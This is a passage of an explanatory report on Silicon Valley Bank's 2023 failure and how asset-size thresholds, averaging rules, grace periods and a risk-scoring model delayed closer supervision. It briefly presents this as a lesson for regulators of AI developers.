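# Silicon Valley Bank and the supervision of fast-growing firms, with lessons for AI regulators

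## What happened to Silicon Valley Bank, and who was watching it?

Silicon Valley Bank was a commercial bank in Santa Clara, California, that served technology and life-science companies and the investors who funded them. It opened in 1983 and grew gradually for more than three decades. Its assets then tripled, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March 2023, two days after it announced a loss on bond sales and one day after depositors began a run. It had been one of the thirty largest banks in the United States, and few American bank failures have been larger.

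Government examiners had been examining Silicon Valley Bank for years before it failed. American banks are subject to both regulation, the written rules that apply to every firm of a class, and supervision, in which officials continually examine a particular firm, read its internal papers, question its managers and tell it what to fix. The bank's supervisors had documented many of its weaknesses, but they were still drafting their first enforcement action when it failed. Officials who oversee developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar timing problem, because they have to decide which companies to watch closely and when to step in while those companies are changing quickly.

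### A bank for start-ups

A start-up typically raises a large sum from venture capital funds and keeps it in a bank, spending it over the following months or years. By its own count, Silicon Valley Bank served nearly half of the country's venture-backed technology and life-science companies, and some of its loan agreements required borrowers to keep their deposits with it. When venture funding and stock-market listings boomed in 2020 and 2021, the bank's deposits rose from $103.2 billion in 2020 to $191.4 billion in 2021, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General. Federal Reserve staff calculated that the parent company's assets grew by 271 percent in the three years to the end of 2021, against 29 percent for all banks, in *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the central bank's own review of the failure.

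These deposits rose and fell together because the depositors worked in the same few industries, drew on the same investors and depended on the same funding cycle. At the end of 2022, about 94 percent of the bank's deposits by value were also uninsured. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, which is very little for a company that keeps its payroll and a year's running costs in one account. Uninsured depositors can lose money if the bank fails, so they have good reason to leave at the first serious doubt. The bank's managers expected loyalty to keep their clients at the bank, and the Federal Reserve OIG concluded that the supervisors seemed to presume the same.

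Silicon Valley Bank used the money mainly to buy bonds, whereas most banks mainly lend. The bonds were mostly US Treasuries and mortgage-backed securities issued by government-linked agencies. The table compares the bank's parent company at the end of 2022 with the average for other American banking groups that had more than $100 billion in assets, excluding the very largest.

| Measure, end of 2022 | Silicon Valley Bank's parent | Other large banking groups |
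| --- | --- | --- |
| Uninsured deposits, share of all deposits | 94% | 41% |
| Loans, share of total assets | 35% | 58% |
| Securities, share of total assets | 55% | 25% |
| Held-to-maturity bonds, share of securities | 78% | 42% |
| Core capital, share of risk-weighted assets | 12% | 10% |

The last row is odd because, on the standard measure, this bank had more capital than its peers. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. But the standard measure weights assets mainly by the risk that a borrower will not repay. The US government was going to repay these bonds, so the measure largely left out the danger in holding them.

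### Why rising interest rates hurt it

A bond pays a fixed rate of interest. If newly issued bonds start to pay more, nobody will give full price for the old one, and its market value drops until a buyer would earn about the same return on either. The longer the bond still has to run, the larger the drop. Bond investors summarise this sensitivity in a number called duration, expressed in years, and use a simple approximation:

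percentage change in price ≈ −duration × change in yield (in percentage points)

At the end of 2022, the bank's held-to-maturity bonds, the largest part of its portfolio, had an average duration of 6.2 years. The bank valued them in its accounts at about $91 billion. A rise of one percentage point in market yields therefore cut their market value by roughly 6.2 percent, or $5.6 billion. The bank's equity, its stated assets minus its debts, was about $15.5 billion, so a rise of about 2.75 points was enough to cause a loss equal to that equity.

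Something very close to that happened. The Federal Reserve's policy rate went from 0.25 percent in March 2022 to 4.5 percent in December, and longer-term yields rose too, though by less. By the end of the year the unrealised loss on the held-to-maturity bonds, the gap between their book value and what they would fetch, had grown from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion. That is 16.7 percent of $91 billion, which on the formula corresponds to a rise in yields of about 2.7 points. It is also 98 percent of the bank's equity. (The formula is only an approximation, and mortgage bonds complicate it: when rates go up, homeowners stop refinancing, the bonds take longer to pay out, and their duration lengthens.)

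Almost none of this showed in the headline accounts. Under American accounting rules, a bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures, and is able to, may carry it at cost. It must disclose the market value, but it does not deduct any loss from its equity. Silicon Valley Bank classed other bonds as available for sale and carried them at market value, so the $2.5 billion loss on those had already reduced its reported equity. If a bank sells part of a held-to-maturity portfolio, it must generally restate all of it at market value. Silicon Valley Bank therefore could not sell a few of these bonds to raise cash without deducting the whole $15.2 billion loss from its equity.

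All of this was also public. On 22 February 2023, the Financial Times' *Silicon Valley Bank profit squeeze in tech downturn attracts short sellers* (2023) reported that bonds on the bank's books at $91 billion had a market value of $76 billion.

A Treasury bond pays in full at maturity, so the bank's losses would stay on paper only if it could hold its bonds until then. The bonds yielded 1.64 percent, so the bank needed depositors to leave their money in place at low interest rates. As rates rose, customers moved money from accounts that paid no interest into accounts that did. Venture funding fell sharply in the second half of 2022, so start-ups were spending their deposits without replenishing them, and the bank borrowed to replace the money. Its wholesale borrowing (loans from other institutions rather than customers' deposits) rose from $121 million in the first quarter of 2022 to $18.4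 billion in October. During the same year, its managers removed the hedges, contracts that would have gained value as rates rose, because they projected that rates would fall again. The Federal Reserve OIG called the complete removal a significant error.

### Three days in March

On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of its available-for-sale bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by issuing shares. The company meant to reassure investors, but depositors took the news as a sign of distress. On the same day another Californian bank, Silvergate, said it would wind itself down.

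On Thursday customers withdrew about $42 billion, a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits. Venture investors and company founders talked to one another on social media and moved their money almost in unison. That evening and early the next morning, the bank told its supervisors that it expected to lose another $100 billion on Friday, which would have brought the two-day total to roughly 85 percent of its deposits. The runs in two of the largest bank collapses of the 2008 crisis were smaller and slower. The Federal Reserve cites estimates that Wachovia lost about $10 billion over eight days and Washington Mutual $19 billion over sixteen.

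Silicon Valley Bank did not have the cash or the collateral to pay. It had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for lending to banks, and it did not have the right collateral in place there. The Federal Reserve's reviewers doubted that better preparation would have saved the bank, but they thought it could have made the failure more orderly. On Friday morning the California regulator took possession of the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver, to take over the failed bank and settle its debts.

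Two days later, after Signature Bank in New York had also failed, the Treasury Secretary approved an emergency exception that let the FDIC protect every depositor at both banks, however large the account. Shareholders and bondholders were not protected, as Marc Labonte notes in the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The parent company filed for bankruptcy on 17 March.

The failure's cost to the FDIC's insurance fund is still not settled. The FDIC first estimated it at about $20 billion on 26 March 2023, then lowered the estimate to about $16.1 billion in May 2023. That is the last dated figure in the official reviews for Silicon Valley Bank alone. Later official totals also include Signature Bank. The FDIC put the combined loss at $22.5 billion as of March 2024. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025), a rule on how other banks repay the fund, gives $16.7 billion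 as of September 2025, but this counts only the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at the two banks. An undated copy of the FDIC's list of failed banks, on BankRegReports' *Bank Failure* page, shows about $19 billion for Silicon Valley Bank alone, so $16.1 billion may be too low.

On 28 August 2026, a federal judge allowed the FDIC to keep $1.71 billion that the bank's former parent had held on deposit there, finding that the parent's management had negligently put yield ahead of safety (Williams, 2026, *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*). The FDIC had been counting the parent's claim to that money as a loss. Other banks bear the cost of the depositor guarantee, whatever the final amount. The FDIC has charged it to the roughly 110 banking groups that had more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits.

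### The agencies

Silicon Valley Bank held a charter from the state of California and had chosen to join the Federal Reserve System, so both the state and the Federal Reserve supervised it.

The Federal Reserve has two layers. The Board of Governors in Washington writes the rules and designs the supervision programmes, and twelve regional Reserve Banks examine banks under authority the Board delegates to them. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised Silicon Valley Bank. It had formal authority over the bank's ratings, but its staff sought the agreement of Board staff before changing one. The same Board staff graded San Francisco's supervisory work every year. Enforcement was even less delegated, since an action against a bank with more than $100 billion in assets needed approval from Board staff.

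California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation conducted many of the examinations jointly with the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and signed the resulting letters. As the chartering authority, it also closed the bank. The FDIC insured deposits at the bank, which put its fund at risk, and became receiver on the day the bank failed. It was not the bank's main federal supervisor.

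Two other bodies became involved only after the bank failed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, must by law review any use of the emergency exception that protected the depositors. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, an internal watchdog, must review the Fed's supervision of any bank whose failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million.

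### Two supervisory portfolios

The Federal Reserve sorts banks into supervisory portfolios, mainly by size. Banks in the same portfolio get the same programme, with roughly the same intensity. Two of these portfolios are relevant to Silicon Valley Bank.

The regional portfolio covers American banking firms with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets. For each firm, a Reserve Bank names one official as the central point of contact and gives that person a small staff. They follow the bank's reports through the year, meet its managers and carry out examinations at set times. A scoring system called Bank Exams Tailored to Risk combines financial indicators with examiners' judgement to class a bank's activities as low, moderate or high risk. These classes help determine how many hours examiners spend, and are meant to reduce the work for low-risk banks and free up staff for the others.

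The large-bank portfolio covers foreign banks and American firms with $100 billion or more, except the eight largest, which have their own programme. Each firm has a dedicated team, monitoring between examinations is heavier, and Board staff are more closely involved. The teams also run "horizontal" examinations, asking several banks the same questions at once so that supervisors can compare the answers. Large banks must also meet stricter rules, called the enhanced prudential standards, on capital, liquidity (the ability to meet withdrawals), stress testing and risk management.

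Silicon Valley Bank began moving from the regional portfolio to the large-bank portfolio in February 2021, when it crossed the $100 billion threshold. The threshold had been $50 billion until 2018.

### Ratings, findings and orders

Supervisors give their overall opinion of a bank in a CAMELS rating, named after the six things examiners grade: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, which includes the risk from changing interest rates. Examiners mark each component from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), where 2 is satisfactory and 3 is less than satisfactory. They also give the bank an overall mark on the same scale. They use judgement to set this mark instead of averaging the six, so one bad component need not lower it.

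The parent company had a separate rating, and the scale changed when the company moved to a different supervisory portfolio. Below $100 billion in assets, it was rated from 1 to 5. Above $100 billion, the Federal Reserve grades a company on capital, on liquidity, and on governance and controls, each as "Broadly Meets Expectations", "Conditionally Meets Expectations", "Deficient-1" or "Deficient-2". One "Deficient-1" is enough for the company to lose its "well managed" status, and with it the freedom to make certain acquisitions.

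Ratings describe a bank's condition, and supervisors issue findings to get particular weaknesses fixed. There are two grades of finding. A "matter requiring attention" obliges the bank to correct a problem over a reasonable period, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" is for problems of significant importance and urgency. Examiners can instead give the bank a written advisory or a spoken observation, which carries much less force. Banks and supervisors keep ratings and findings confidential, so Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could not have known about them.

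If a bank does not fix the problems described in findings, supervisors can escalate by lowering its rating. They can then negotiate a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank's directors agree in writing to correct stated problems. This is an informal enforcement action and normally stays private. After that, regulators can issue formal orders, which are public and legally binding, and can back them with fines.

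Few of these steps are automatic. According to the Federal Reserve, a "Deficient-1" grade creates a presumption that an informal enforcement action will follow, but supervisors can rebut the presumption, and there is no deadline for drafting the action. The memorandum for Silicon Valley Bank had to pass through the San Francisco Reserve Bank, two divisions of the Board and the California regulator. One part of American bank law, "prompt corrective action", does require supervisors to take set measures once a bank's capital drops below set levels. Congress created it in 1991, after regulators in the 1980s had let troubled banks stay open, which made many of the eventual losses larger. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital stayed well above those levels to the end because it did not reflect the loss on the bank's largest block of bonds. Every step against the bank therefore depended on officials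 deciding to take it. They had issued findings for years and downgraded the bank in August 2022, but the memorandum was still a draft on the day the bank closed.

Most of the public record of those decisions comes from three official reviews. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the central bank's review of its own conduct and published it on 28 April 2023. The same day, the GAO released *Bank Regulation* (2023), a preliminary study of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. On 25 September 2023, the Federal Reserve OIG published its review of the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank from January 2018 to the bank's failure.

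## Why did the bank triple in size before stricter rules applied?

Silicon Valley Bank's assets had already tripled by January 2022, when the first rules triggered by its new size began to apply. Much of the delay resulted from decisions Congress and the Federal Reserve made before the boom. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. The stricter rules also depended on a bank's average size over four quarters, which lagged well behind its current size when it was growing this fast. Most of the rules then allowed a grace period after the average crossed the threshold.

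### The growth, quarter by quarter

The parent company, SVB Financial Group, reported its total assets at the end of each quarter in its April earnings releases from 2019 to 2022. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | 31 March | 30 June | 30 September | 31 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 53.5 | 55.9 | 58.1 | 56.9 |
| 2019 | 60.2 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| 2020 | 75.0 | 85.7 | 96.9 | 115.5 |
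| 2021 | 142.3 | 163.4 | 191.0 | 211.5 |
| 2022 | 220.4 | | | |

From March 2018 to December 2019 the group grew by about a third, which is brisk but not alarming. The acceleration started in the spring of 2020. In the first three months of 2021 alone, assets rose by 23 percent. Growth then slowed sharply after the end of 2021, and the total peaked at $220.4 billion in March 2022. (The Federal Reserve OIG gives $217 billion for that date, but its figure covers the bank without the rest of the group.)

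Deposits funded $127 billion of the $140 billion in assets that the group added in the two years to December 2021. The purchase of Boston Private, a private bank and wealth manager, accounted for part of the growth in the third quarter of 2021, but the group had already more than doubled in size by then.

Over the same two years, its held-to-maturity bonds, which later lost much of their market value, grew from $13.8 billion to $98.2 billion. The group bought $23.5 billion of them in the first quarter of 2021 but added only a net $0.5 billion in the first quarter of 2022. It had therefore built almost the whole portfolio before the rules for large banks applied.

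### How the line moved from $50 billion to $100 billion

Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, American banks generally faced the same safety rules whatever their size, as Labonte explains in *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2023). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to write enhanced prudential standards for large banks. The Act set the trigger for these standards at $50 billion in assets. A trigger here is a measured quantity or event that moves a firm into closer oversight. The large-bank portfolio also started at $50 billion.

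Silicon Valley Bank reached that size around the end of 2017. Its managers and regional examiners began discussing its move to the large-bank portfolio. On 2 July 2018, the Federal Reserve gave the group extra time to comply with some of the standards.

By then Congress had passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 (EGRRCPA). The law raised the general asset threshold for enhanced standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. It exempted banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets from most of those standards. For banks with $100 billion to $250 billion, it let the Federal Reserve apply individual standards if doing so would promote financial stability or the bank's soundness.

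The law also raised the size at which a bank had to run its own yearly stress test, an estimate of its losses in a severe downturn, from $10 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had been required to run these tests from 2014 to 2018, could now stop. Dodd-Frank's risk management requirement, under which a bank must have a chief risk officer, still applied at $50 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023), the bank reportedly had no permanent chief risk officer from April 2022 to January 2023.

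In July 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank portfolio to $100 billion to match the law. This was the Federal Reserve's own decision, because the law covered the enhanced standards and no statute requires heightened supervision of large banks. Its review of the failure found that the change delayed heightened supervision of the group by at least three years. The dates are consistent with that finding, since the bank was at the old threshold around the end of 2017 and began moving to the large-bank portfolio in February 2021. With the deadline gone, the bank's managers also made no plan to prepare for the enhanced standards.

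The Federal Reserve completed the new system in October 2019 with the tailoring rule, which sorts large banking groups into four categories. The table gives the categories for American groups.

| Category | Which groups | Federal Reserve's stress test | Company's own stress test | Internal liquidity stress test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | The eight that regulators class as systemically important worldwide | Every year | Every year | Monthly |
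| II | Over $700 billion in assets, or over $100 billion with at least $75 billion in cross-border activity | Every year | Every year | Monthly |
| III | Over $250 billion, or over $100 billion with at least $75 billion in nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure | Every year | Every two years | Monthly |
| IV | Other groups with $100 billion to $250 billion | Every two years | None | Quarterly |

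Silicon Valley Bank's parent was in Category IV, the least strict category. The rule includes several measures of risk besides size, but not the speed of growth. A group that grew from $50 billion to $110 billion over thirty years would be in the same category as one that did so in three years.

The enhanced standards also applied only to banks with a holding company above them. Zions, a Utah bank, dropped its holding company in 2018, reportedly to escape the standards. Signature Bank and First Republic had no holding company either. Both had more than $100 billion in assets when they failed in 2023, and most of the standards had never applied to them.

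### Why a four-quarter average lags

A group entered Category IV when its average assets over four consecutive quarters passed $100 billion. A growing firm therefore entered after its assets first passed that level, because the average included earlier quarters when it was smaller.

Suppose a firm doubles in size every year. It then grows by about 19 percent a quarter, so its assets one, two and three quarters ago were 84, 71 and 59 percent of what they are now. If A stands for its current assets:

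average of the last four quarter-ends = A × (1 + 0.841 + 0.707 + 0.595) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.786 × A

By the time its average assets reach $100 billion, the fast-growing bank actually has about $127 billion, while a bank growing at 5 percent a year has about $102 billion. The average takes a little over four months to catch up in both cases, so the gap comes from how much each bank grows during that delay.

Here is the calculation with the group's actual figures, in billions of dollars. The last column averages the assets the group held during each quarter, rather than on the quarter's last day.

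| Date | Assets on the day | Average of four quarter-ends | Average of four quarterly averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September 2020 | 96.9 | 82.2 | 77.1 |
| 31 December 2020 | 115.5 | 93.3 | 85.7 |
| 31 March 2021 | 142.3 | 110.1 | 98.8 |
| 30 June 2021 | 163.4 | 129.5 | 116.9 |

At the end of 2020, the group's assets were well over the $100 billion threshold, but its average was well under it. The group would have needed assets of about $142 billion that day to bring the average up to $100 billion, and it reached that size three months later. On quarter-end figures, the average crossed the threshold on 31 March 2021, when the group's assets were already 42 percent above it. The overshoot is larger than in the worked example because the test is applied only once a quarter, and the group grew by $27 billion in that quarter.

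The official date is even later. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, the group crossed the threshold in the second quarter of 2021, the same quarter that the measure in the last column would give. By the end of that quarter, the group had $163.4 billion in assets. It first appeared on the Federal Reserve's list of Category IV firms in November 2021, when it had close to $200 billion.

### The grace periods

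Even after the bank crossed the size threshold, some of the stricter rules did not yet apply. The Federal Reserve reconstructed when each rule took effect, or would have taken effect if the bank had survived.

| Date | What happened or began to apply |
| --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | Assets pass $100 billion |
| February 2021 | Hand-over to the large-bank portfolio begins |
| Second quarter of 2021 | Four-quarter average officially reaches $100 billion |
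| January 2022 | Monthly liquidity reports begin, and the capital-planning rule applies |
| 5 April 2022 | First capital plan due |
| Third quarter of 2022 | Rules on liquidity risk and quarterly liquidity stress tests apply |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | Two standard liquidity ratios would have applied, at reduced strength |
| 2024 | First supervisory stress test would have taken place |
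| 1 October 2024 | Capital requirement based on that test would have taken effect |

Two rules combined to delay the group's first supervisory stress test, which the Federal Reserve runs itself. A firm that crossed $100 billion by 30 September of one year had to comply from 1 January of the second year after that, so a crossing in 2021 meant January 2023. But the Federal Reserve tested Category IV firms only in even-numbered years, which moved the first test to 2024. The resulting capital requirement would have taken effect almost four years after the group's assets first passed $100 billion. Under the old $50 billion trigger, its first supervisory test would have come in 2020.

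The basic capital minimums stayed the same when the group crossed the threshold, so they added no protection in the meantime. In its first capital plan, in April 2022, the group had to project its sources and uses of capital over nine quarters, under both expected and stressed conditions. By then the group was at its peak size and the Federal Reserve had begun to raise interest rates.

The liquidity rules came a few months after that. They required the group to estimate its cash needs under stress over four periods (overnight, 30 days, 90 days and a year) and to hold enough highly liquid assets to cover the 30-day need. Before it failed, the group did not hold enough to meet its own test. The liquidity rules were probably the most relevant of the new requirements, and the bank had been under them for less than nine months when depositors ran.

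The two standard liquidity ratios had a separate threshold. One measures whether a firm could meet 30 days of withdrawals, and the other whether it has stable funding for a year. A Category IV group had to comply only if its weighted average short-term wholesale funding reached $50 billion. Silicon Valley Bank's parent reached that level in December 2022. The rule then gave it until the last quarter of 2023 to comply, more than six months after the bank closed.

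Labonte considers the slow phase-in critical in this case because the bank was growing so quickly. That seems right about the timing, but it is harder to say whether applying the rules sooner would have saved the bank. The 2022 stress test, for example, assumed that interest rates on Treasuries would fall.

### The cliff at $100 billion

Supervisors can pay closer attention to a firm while stricter rules are still phasing in, but in this case closer attention depended on the same $100 billion threshold. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers about a "cliff effect", in which SVB moved abruptly from the lighter supervisory programme to the heavier one. A new team, new kinds of examination, closer monitoring and the enhanced standards all had to be set up in a short time.

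Below the threshold, supervision varied little with a bank's size. When the Federal Reserve raised the threshold, its regional portfolio had to take in banks up to twice the previous maximum size. Staff told the Federal Reserve OIG that the Board gave regional examiners no additional guidance or training for these larger banks. One Board official said that supervision in the portfolio became more "small bank like", and that banks with $10 billion and $95 billion in assets got the same treatment. Silicon Valley Bank had $97 billion in assets in September 2020.

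Supervisors could have stepped up supervision gradually as the bank approached $100 billion in assets, the threshold for stricter rules. They had plenty of warning, because the bank's managers were forecasting further growth and planning an acquisition. According to interviews in the Federal Reserve's review, one reason they held back was that policymakers and senior leaders at the Board worried about supervisors "pulling forward" the enhanced standards, or applying them to a firm that had not yet reached the threshold. The Federal Reserve OIG likewise found that officials in both San Francisco and Washington wanted to avoid appearing to do this. In practice, the threshold therefore also limited how closely supervisors would examine a bank below it. The team for the large-bank portfolio was not complete until August 2022.

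### The case for thresholds and grace periods

The worry about applying rules early was reasonable. Congress had just decided that banks under $100 billion should be free of most of these standards, and an examiner who imposed them anyway would have been overriding that decision one bank at a time. A published size threshold prevents this. Anyone can check whether a bank has crossed it, officials cannot change it for a bank they dislike, and managers can budget for it in advance.

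Stricter rules are also costly because stress tests and liquidity models need specialist staff and data systems. A bank has to pay for much of this whether it has $60 billion or $600 billion in assets. Supporters of the 2018 law argued that smaller banks should not face the same requirements because their failure was less likely to endanger the financial system. Opponents replied that the savings would go mainly to the banks, while the public took on the extra risk. The bank failures of March 2023 weakened the supporters' argument. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature each had less than $250 billion in assets, but regulators made an emergency guarantee of their deposits because they feared a general run.

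Averaging is easier to defend because, without it, one large deposit on the last day of a quarter could push a bank into a stricter category, and a withdrawal the next week could take it out again. Silicon Valley Bank's customers did move very large sums in and out. In late 2020 it would also have been reasonable to wonder whether the new deposits would last.

One reason for grace periods is that a firm cannot build a working stress-testing department in a month. The Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank was unprepared for the enhanced standards even with the time it got. If the rules had applied at once, the bank would most likely have broken several of them. Knowing that in 2021 might have been useful, but it would not by itself have produced the missing models and staff. One of the group's directors seems to have thought the problem unavoidable, telling supervisors in 2022 that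 controls always lag growth.

Grace periods give a bank a fixed amount of time to prepare for stricter rules, but a fast-growing bank can change a great deal in a few quarters. A bank that passes $100 billion while growing at 5 percent a year has about $106 billion fourteen months later, so the delayed rules apply to a bank of roughly the same size. Silicon Valley Bank's parent passed $100 billion in the last quarter of 2020 and had roughly doubled in size, to $211.5 billion, when its first new obligations began in January 2022.

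In addition, the legal timetable applied only to the rules. It did not stop the Federal Reserve from sending more examiners to a bank with $75 billion or $95 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve itself had set the boundary between the two supervisory portfolios.

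## Where did supervisors spend their time while the bank grew?

The Federal Reserve was free to send more examiners to Silicon Valley Bank before the stricter rules applied, but it sent fewer. Examiners' hours at the bank fell from 2017 to 2020 and rose only after the bank moved to the large-bank portfolio in 2021. The table shows the Federal Reserve OIG's counts of hours alongside the bank's assets at the end of 2019 and 2020 and in August 2022.

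| Year | Assets, $ billion | Hours the allocation model recommended | Hours examiners spent | Hours spent per $1 billion of assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 71.0 | 4,870 | 7,919 | 112 |
| 2020 | 115.5 | 3,920 | 6,872 | 59 |
| 2022 | 211 | Model no longer applied | 24,719 | 117 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because a bank with twice the assets does not need twice the examination. Examiners' hours per billion dollars of assets fell by nearly half in 2020. Total hours had tripled by 2022, but that only brought the ratio back to about its 2019 level. At 2,000 working hours a year, the 2020 total is about three and a half full-time people.

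Across the Federal Reserve System, supervision headcount fell by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Each supervisor therefore had on average about 41 percent more in assets to cover, though part of that increase was inflation. Headcount had grown steadily from 2009 to 2016, but in 2017 the System adopted a budget approach that required trade-offs between priorities, and new supervision posts needed the endorsement of Board staff. The reviewers could not say how much the staffing shortage affected Silicon Valley Bank. They thought newer concerns, such as cybersecurity, might also have drawn some examiners away.

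Supervisory hours at Silicon Valley Bank fell by 13 percent in 2020 alone, more than a 3 percent fall in headcount can explain by itself. The Federal Reserve was also deciding which banks needed its examiners most, and Silicon Valley Bank ranked low under its methods.

### How a model set examination hours

For banks below $100 billion in assets, examiners planned their work with Bank Exams Tailored to Risk (BETR), the scoring system that sorts a bank's activities by risk. The Federal Reserve's *Bank Exams Tailored to Risk (BETR)* (2019), a letter to the heads of supervision at the Reserve Banks, formally introduced the system in response to Congress's call for more tailored supervision, as Bondarenko, Henderson and Nankivel (2020) explain in *Improved Risk Identification Helps Tailor Examinations to Banks' Risk Levels*. The system works in five steps:

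1. Analysts collect indicators for each kind of risk, mostly from the bank's quarterly financial reports. For credit risk these can include fast loan growth, heavy lending to one sector and late payments.
2. A statistical model combines the indicators into an estimate of how likely the bank is to do badly over the next 12 to 24 months if markets turn against it. Doing badly can mean a severe loss or a downgrade, for example.
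3. The estimate puts that activity in a low, moderate or high risk tier.
4. Examiners who know something the model leaves out, such as a planned change of strategy, can move the activity to another tier. They have to record their reasons.
5. The tier determines a range of suggested hours and a set of procedures. In a low tier, examiners carry out fewer procedures and do less checking of their own.

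For Silicon Valley Bank in 2020, this process produced 2,880 hours for credit risk and 50 for liquidity, the same liquidity figure as in 2019. Fifty hours is little more than one person's working week, and the bank held about $100 billion in deposits by the end of 2020.

The bank's apparent strength helps to explain the small number. Supervisors gave its liquidity the top CAMELS rating, 1, every year from 2017 to 2021. Their May 2021 report described its liquid assets as ample, at 51 percent of total assets. But this ratio rises when a bank buys government bonds with new deposits, and it does not show whether the depositors might all leave together or what the bonds would fetch if interest rates rose. One Board official told the Federal Reserve OIG that, because the bank had so much liquidity, regional examiners did not look at its risk management in detail.

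This arrangement can also reinforce itself. Examiners with few hours for liquidity are less likely to find the weaknesses that would justify a higher tier. If they miss those weaknesses, the bank keeps its good ratings and short examinations.

The model was also a poor fit for Silicon Valley Bank. According to a Board official, its developers built it for community banks (under $10 billion in assets) and tested it only on how those banks fared around the 2008 crisis. There were too few regional banks to test it on. The small banks that failed after the crisis failed mostly because of bad loans. A model based on their experience would therefore probably direct examiners to a bank's loans, but Silicon Valley Bank's fatal losses were in government-backed bonds.

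Independent checks on the models were also behind schedule. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model* (2022) looked at the 11 BETR and early-warning models then in use. By July 2022, only two had undergone both an internal review and an independent validation, and seven had undergone neither. The committee responsible for the internal reviews was made up of volunteers with other jobs.

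Examiners were supposed to use their own judgement to correct the model's recommended hours, and to some extent they did. In 2019, San Francisco's regional team spent 63 percent more hours than the model recommended, and in 2020 it spent 75 percent more. Some staff told the Federal Reserve OIG that they could challenge the recommendations, while others believed they had to accept them. One called the recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff", and an official said that all Reserve Banks were expected to stay close to them.

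Later evidence suggests that examiners can override the model when their managers let them. *The Bank Exams Tailored to Risk Process Promotes Risk-Focused Supervision* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2025) studied examinations of community banks in 2022 and 2023. Only one of 16 examination staff reported pressure to keep to the suggested hours, although some remembered pressure to accept the model's risk tiers when the system was new. Five of the 18 sampled examinations involved banks with unusual business models, and in all five the examiners put some activities in a higher tier than the model had. But many of these examinations took place after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when examiners had reason to distrust a low score.

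### What the regional team examined

The regional team's extra hours did not lead to a closer look at the bank's deposits and bonds. The Federal Reserve OIG lists 18 safety examinations and inspections that began between January 2018 and December 2020:

| Subject | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Information technology | 4 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 4 |
| Loans and credit risk | 3 |
| Full examination of the bank | 3 |
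| Inspection of the parent company | 2 |
| Internal audit | 1 |
| Corporate governance and risk management | 1 |

None of these was devoted to liquidity or interest-rate risk. The three full examinations covered both, but only alongside everything else in the CAMELS rating. Examiners found real problems in the areas they chose, particularly in information technology. Their programme was reasonable for a mid-sized lender, but this bank's main business was taking very large deposits and investing them in bonds.

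The bank had about three permanent examiners while it was in the regional portfolio. Others joined for particular examinations, generally from a pool that served community and regional banks. Many interviewees thought the team was understaffed. Some also said that examiners judged the bank by their experience with smaller ones, which made certain weaknesses less apparent to them. One interviewee said that "everyone underappreciated that rapid growth always exposes cracks." Regional examiners tended to rely on financial results, and the bank's were excellent.

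The pandemic then prevented some of the examinations they had planned. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve paused on-site work at regional banks, and in July it ranked its supervisory activities in five tiers. The top two included no work on regional banks, the third covered high-risk regional banks, and other regional banks came lower. Officials classed Silicon Valley Bank as low risk because its customers were technology companies and investors, which the pandemic was hurting less than hotels and restaurants. This was a sensible way to predict which borrowers might default, but the same customers were about to deposit more money than the bank could safely manage. The group's assets grew by more than half between the end of March and the end of December.

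Regional supervisors cancelled five examinations of the bank that year. Two were on the quality of its loans, and the other three were on money laundering, international business and nonbank activities. Since none was on liquidity or interest-rate risk, supervisors probably missed little direct information about the weaknesses that later caused the bank to fail. But the cancellations reduced their contact with the bank during its first large surge of deposits. They continued to monitor it remotely and started another full examination in November.

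The inspector general's first finding was that regional supervision had not evolved with the bank's size and complexity. The inspector general attributed this to the lighter framework after 2018, too few examiners and hours, a lack of large-bank experience and the pandemic pause. The first three recommendations follow from these causes. The Board should consider adjusting regional supervision for a bank's size, complexity and rapid growth, and train staff accordingly. It should assess whether BETR suits regional banks, especially those that are growing fast or have concentrated business models. It should also change how supervisors plan their work so that they turn to the most important risks sooner. The Board agreed to all three, with a deadline of 31 December 2024, and said it might stop using BETR for some or all regional banks.

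### A new team, after the threshold

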